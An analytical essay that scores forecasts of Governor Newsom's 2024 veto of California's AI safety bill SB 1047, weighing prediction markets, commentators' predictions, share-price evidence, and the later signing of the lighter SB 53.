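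These reasons had to be strong to raise the chance of a veto from 15 per cent to even. A 15 per cent chance means odds of 15 to 85, and an even chance means odds of 1 to 1, so a forecaster must believe that the bill's unusual features are 85/15, or about 5.7, times as common among bills Newsom vetoes as among bills he signs. That ratio would be far too high for an ordinary bill that a few lobbyists opposed, but very few bills attract opponents as powerful as SB 1047's. KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* (2024), published in early September by the San Francisco public broadcaster, already reported signs that industry pressure could defeat the bill. The participants who defended a high estimate before the outcome was known had the better argument.

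### The "chilling effect" remarks

On 17 September Newsom made his first direct comments on SB 1047, at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. He worried about the bill's outsized impact and its "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. He also distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks and said that he could not solve for everything, but he did not say whether he would sign or veto the bill.

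Mowshowitz later recounted that the bill's chances on Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 per cent on the day of the governor's remarks, before the governor had said whether he would sign it. The odds of a veto rose from 54:46 to 4:1, so traders were in effect treating the remarks as about 3.4 times as likely to come from a governor who would veto the bill as from one who would let it become law. This seems about right. A governor planning to sign would have had little reason to repeat one of the opponents' main arguments at a technology conference, though he might still have voiced doubts to show them that he had listened.

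Mowshowitz called his next weekly post "The Governor Ponders", treating the decision as still open, which it barely was at a 20 per cent chance.

### The scores

Because the bill failed, the Brier score for each forecast is simply the square of the probability it gave to the bill becoming law.

| Forecast | Chance of becoming law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bills Newsom did not veto in 2024 | 84% | 0.71 |
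| Even chance | 50% | 0.25 |
| Polymarket before the remarks | 46% | 0.21 |
| Mowshowitz's Manifold market, 20 September | 26% | 0.07 |
| Three-way Manifold market, 20 September | 23% | 0.05 |
| Polymarket after the remarks | 20% | 0.04 |

The base rate was a poor forecast. The exact figure of 84 per cent was only available once Newsom had acted on all the year's bills, but the forum's 15 per cent chance of a veto would have scored slightly worse, at 0.72. The Polymarket traders' most useful contribution was to move a long way from this starting point before Newsom spoke, though their score was still only a little better than that of an even chance.

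Most of the later improvement in forecasts came from what Newsom himself said. Anyone who forecast after 17 September had heard from the only person whose decision mattered, so it would be unfair to compare their scores with those of forecasts made in August.

Mowshowitz can't be placed in this table because his August statements are compatible with a forecast of either 30 or 70 per cent. He avoided the large penalty for a supporter who was confident the bill would be signed, but he also gave up any credit for predicting the veto. With his trading experience, he could have published a probability at any point, and that would have informed his readers better.

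### Was the veto obvious?

Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, amid what *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) described as "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley. Dean Ball then said the veto had been "obvious to everyone paying attention" since the "chilling effect" remarks. He called the prediction markets "low-iq throughout" and suggested they might have had too little trading. Mowshowitz replied that traders on Polymarket and Manifold had clearly not thought the result was certain. If it was so obvious, he asked, "Why did such folks not take the Free Money?"

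With the market putting the bill's chance of becoming law at 20 per cent, a contract paying $1 if it failed cost about 80 cents. A trader who was sure of a veto could have expected a 25 per cent return in under two weeks, and one who thought a veto 95 per cent likely could have expected about 19 per cent. If enough traders had acted on that second view, the price of a contract on the bill becoming law would have fallen towards 5 cents.

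But the argument is weaker than Mowshowitz made it sound. Manifold's traders were mostly playing for points. Polymarket did not accept American customers in 2024, so many of the people who knew Sacramento best could not legally trade there. Only about $554,000 was traded over the life of the market, so a professional would have had little to win and little reason to study one California bill. A market that small can stay wrong for two weeks even when well-informed people know better. Ball had allowed for this when he mentioned the lack of trading.

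Ball's claim has a different problem. He made it after the veto, and many outcomes look obvious once they have happened. A bet or forecast recorded on 18 September would have been much better evidence. The veto itself does little to show whether he or the markets had the better estimate. If "obvious" means 97 per cent, a veto was only about 1.2 times as likely on his view as on Polymarket's 80 per cent.

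Newsom's comment about the last person on the call suggests that he might still have been open to persuasion. He may have been pretending to be undecided, as politicians often do when both sides are still lobbying them. But outsiders could not be sure, so it was reasonable to give a one-in-five chance that he would let the bill become law. Mowshowitz was right that the veto was not certain, although his best evidence for this was what Newsom had said rather than what traders had failed to buy.

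## His explanation of the veto and his predictions of what would follow

On 1 October 2024, two days after the veto, Mowshowitz published *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, which reproduces the governor's message with replies between its paragraphs. He thought Newsom had made a political decision and invented a justification for it, and he expected worse laws to follow. Much of this can be checked against SB 53, another Wiener bill on the same subject, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

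### Why he did not believe the governor

One of Newsom's arguments was that the law should restrict particular uses of AI, not the development of large models. Mowshowitz considered this wrong but coherent. He argued that once a capable model is available, people will use it for whatever it can do, and terrorists will ignore rules about permitted uses.

Newsom's second argument was that a bill covering only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. Mowshowitz did not accept that Newsom believed this. He thought Newsom would obviously not have been more likely to sign a bill that also covered small models, since he had been worrying about a "chilling effect" less than two weeks earlier. Mowshowitz suggested three more likely reasons, which might have combined: Newsom feared for industry and innovation, companies lobbied him successfully, or he did what he thought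 would help him become president.

Mowshowitz's question about small models is a good one, but it addresses only the crudest version of Newsom's argument. The governor may have meant that size is the wrong measure because it covers harmless uses of large systems and misses dangerous small ones. Someone who believed that would want a different bill rather than this one extended to more models. Mowshowitz's first reason also overlaps with the official one, since Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill might curtail innovation.

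Dean Ball, a longtime critic of the bill, was the only person Mowshowitz found who took any of Newsom's words as sincere. According to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where Ball sits on the board, he expected more attempts to over-regulate AI and disagreed with the impression on social media that Newsom had given up on regulating it. Mowshowitz agreed, and they were both right.

### Donors and favours

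Scott Alexander published the supporters' account of the veto on Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources. It gives most attention to Ron Conway, a billionaire investor and one of Newsom's closest allies. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway helped organise the technology industry against the recall and gave $200,000. He apparently lobbied against SB 1047, and Alexander thought the governor owed him a lot of favours. Two other influential opponents of the bill, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, may have had similar leverage over Newsom.

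This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial and comes from the losing side. It shows that Conway could expect to be heard, but it does not show what he said or whether it changed the decision. Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

One of his sources offered a more charitable reading, in which Newsom wanted responsibility for safety to fall on the company that turns a model into a product, such as a paralegal tool. Alexander replied that al-Qaeda would not comply with California's rules on fine-tuning. That is a strong objection to the policy, but Newsom could still have sincerely believed in it.

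Ball also suspected that Newsom had timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers game, when few people would notice. Mowshowitz thought the governor had reason to hide it, because a poll whose wording Ball had helped write found 62 per cent for the bill and 25 per cent against. But the deadline was the next day, so Newsom could not have waited much longer.

### Did share prices show that the bill was harmless?

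Mowshowitz argued that if SB 1047 had threatened the AI industry, shares in companies such as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, should have risen when the bill's chances fell. He saw no substantial movement on 17 September, when the bill's odds fell sharply on Polymarket, or on 30 September, when the stock market reopened after the veto, though he gave no figures. Astral Codex Ten reported that on 30 September Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, the same as the NASDAQ index.

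Share prices respond only to the change in a bill's chances, which fell by 26 percentage points on 17 September. If the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 4 per cent, its shares should have risen by about 1 per cent that day (0.26 × 4). They often moved by 2 or 3 per cent in a day for other reasons, so nobody could have picked out such a rise. A 5 per cent jump would have been easier to see, but it would have required a bill that threatened about 19 per cent of Nvidia's value. Alexander put the bill's chances at 33 per cent on the day before the veto, and a fall from that level to zero would have caused the same jump only if the bill threatened about 15 per cent of Nvidia's value. Nvidia was worth roughly $3 trillion, so the test could easily have missed a 4 per cent loss, or $120 billion.

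Other news was also moving prices. Mowshowitz mentioned that a hurricane might have damaged Spruce Pine, the North Carolina source of quartz used to make semiconductors. That news could have pushed chip shares down on 30 September and hidden a rise caused by the veto. On 17 September, investors were waiting for a decision on interest rates the next day. New York trading ends at 1 p.m. San Francisco time, so if Newsom spoke in the afternoon, Mowshowitz was looking at the wrong day's prices.

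The bill would also have covered only a few companies, and two of the most important, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no publicly traded shares. Alexander answered that any damage to startups would have hurt Nvidia, which sells them chips. His argument is reasonable, but much of Nvidia's revenue came from a few giant customers, so startups could have suffered badly without much effect on Nvidia's share price.

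He also cited claims that Uber's shares rose 35 per cent when Californians voted to relax rules on gig workers, as evidence that a single state's law can move share prices. But that vote directly affected Uber's labour costs in a major market, while SB 1047 mostly required safety work from companies that could easily afford it.

The market's reaction is evidence against the most extreme predictions, such as the claim that the bill would devastate the industry. But Mowshowitz went too far in calling it "incompatible" with any substantial effect. He asked what market would provide a better test, and there probably wasn't one, but this one still wasn't sensitive enough to rule out a substantial effect.

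### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces SB 53 from SB 1047 through the veto to that group. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was a member. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group's recommendations still "mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed", except that they barely discussed legal liability.

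| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million, and of large fine-tunes | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
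| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Fines | Up to 10% of training-compute cost, 30% for repeats | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, compared with $100 million under SB 1047. SB 53 largely lets developers choose what to promise, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care.

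SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one respect, because the Attorney General can fine a large developer for breaking its own published plan, whereas SB 1047 allowed fines only after harm or when a threat was imminent. The published plans may also help people who sue after an accident. Transformer pointed out that judges and juries could use them to decide what counts as reasonable care. Ball had made much the same point on a Lawfare podcast after the veto, when he called transparency about safety plans a good idea in general.

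Mowshowitz supported SB 53 but regretted that legislators had removed outside audits, which left the public to trust what companies reported. After the bill passed, he strongly urged Newsom in *AI #134* to sign it, but gave no odds there that Newsom would. Ball told Transformer in early September 2025 that he was roughly 75 per cent confident Newsom would sign by the end of the month. Newsom signed it on 29 September, which gives Ball a Brier score of 0.06.

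### What the second decision implies about the first

SB 53 supports Mowshowitz's view that the size threshold was not Newsom's real objection to SB 1047. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) praises the law's "commonsense guardrails on the development of frontier artificial intelligence models". A year earlier, Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for regulating large models regardless of how people used them. SB 53 kept the threshold for computing power and added one for revenue, and Brookings noted that it applied to only a handful of companies.

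Newsom signed SB 53 even though its opponents raised an argument he had given for vetoing SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill focused on "large developers" and left out others whose models might also be dangerous. In *AI #134*, Mowshowitz asked whether they would really have preferred a bill that covered smaller companies.

There is an innocent explanation for the change. The veto message had objected to "stringent standards", and a governor might accept a crude threshold when the duties attached to it are light. Newsom had also asked for a policy based on evidence, and he could say that his working group had supplied that evidence. The two decisions are consistent if his main concern in 2024 was the burden on industry. In that case, his complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models was at most a secondary reason for the veto,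 as Mowshowitz said.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 in 2025 helps less in choosing among Mowshowitz's own three explanations. Lobbying could explain both decisions, because Newsom still listened to Conway but companies fought the weaker bill less fiercely. Presidential ambition fits both even more easily, and so explains little. Mowshowitz listed it as a possible reason to veto SB 1047, and Transformer listed a possible presidential run as a reason to sign SB 53. Mowshowitz also repeated speculation that powerful people had wanted to deny Wiener a big win, but Newsom gave him one a year after the veto.

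### The predictions

Mowshowitz made the August predictions below in his guide to the bill and the October ones in his post on the veto.

| Date (2024) | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Rejecting SB 1047 is unlikely to lead to a "better" bill | Wrong if "better" means lighter, right if it means safer |
| 20 August | Biden's AI order is "about 50/50 to be gone in a few months" | Gone in five months |
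| 20 August | Congress will not pass anything similar "any time soon" | Right |
| 1 October | SB 1047 was "probably" the lightest-touch bill on offer | Wrong |
| 1 October | Newsom will sign AI bills "more impactful" than those of 2024 | Right |
| 1 October | Newsom wants to regulate those who deploy and use AI | Partly right, but he also signed SB 53 |
| 1 October | Newsom could still come round | He did, to a weaker bill |

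His worst prediction was about how light-touch future laws would be. His August guide ruled out a better light-touch bill altogether. In October he wrote that SB 1047 was "probably" the "most light touch bill that we were ever going to get" and warned opponents that they would regret rejecting it. Opponents got a lighter one within a year, and New York's legislature had also passed a similar measure, the RAISE Act, which was still awaiting the governor's signature in October 2025 (MultiState, 2025). She signed it in December.

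Mowshowitz has a better case on safety. Nothing that followed in California matched SB 1047's audits or its ban on unreasonably risky releases, and SB 53 took effect a year later than SB 1047 would have. But when arguing against the veto, he had said that SB 1047 mainly made developers write, publish and follow a safety plan, which SB 53 also does. By his own account of what mattered most, the veto delayed and weakened the central reform but did not prevent it.

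Ball predicted this more accurately. After the veto, he proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and predicted that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible. Alexander, who quoted the proposal on Astral Codex Ten, doubted that any opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill. SB 53 combined transparency rules with whistleblower protections. It passed the Senate 37–0, Ball called it highly reasonable, and even Meta described it as a step in the right direction. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it, citing lessons from SB 1047.

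### Did California turn to regulating uses?

Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom had called for a future bill limited to risky uses of AI, so Mowshowitz had good reason to expect use-based rules. He feared an ever-growing list of things that anyone deploying AI must do or prevent, like the one he thought the European Union had created with its AI Act. He read Newsom's choice of Li as an adviser as another bad sign. If California could not regulate models or computing power, he saw only "a choice between an EU-style regime and doing essentially nothing."

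California did neither. MultiState described SB 53 as shifting regulatory focus from AI users to developers, the opposite of what Mowshowitz had feared. Newsom signed narrower laws the same autumn, including safety rules for companion chatbots and new labelling requirements for AI-generated media, and California's privacy agency completed rules on automated decisions, including those about jobs and loans. But Newsom also vetoed a bill to restrict how employers use AI to discipline and dismiss workers, the kind of rule Mowshowitz had expected him to favour.

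The choice he offered was also too simple, because an "EU-style regime" includes both the kind of rule he wanted and the kind he disliked. One of his readers pointed out that the EU's AI Act also regulates models by computing power, with extra duties for those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

His October post allowed for a better outcome. It listed several things that might change Newsom's mind, including a shift in his political incentives, a much more capable model such as GPT-5, or advisers who reconsidered. It also said that a better model-based bill was possible "in theory" if the two sides cooperated. The post deserves some credit for this, but its list was long and gave no probabilities, so almost any change of mind would have matched something on it.

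### Washington

The "50/50" forecast for President Biden's executive order on AI, which included reporting requirements for developers of powerful models, is one of the few real probabilities in Mowshowitz's writing on the bill. Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order on his first day in office and did so on 20 January 2025. The forecast scores 0.25, but it was sensible in August because the order's fate depended almost entirely on an election that looked close.

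He was also right that people should "realistically despair" of Congress passing a federal version of SB 1047. When SB 53 became law, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as filling a void that Congress had left. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on evaluating AI risks that same week, as Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop* reported, but Congress has still passed no equivalent of SB 1047.

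Some members of Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025 after Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise on it, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported that the proposal had been revived by September. In 2024 Mowshowitz had assumed that any federal law replacing California's would contain its own safety rules, and had said he would welcome one.
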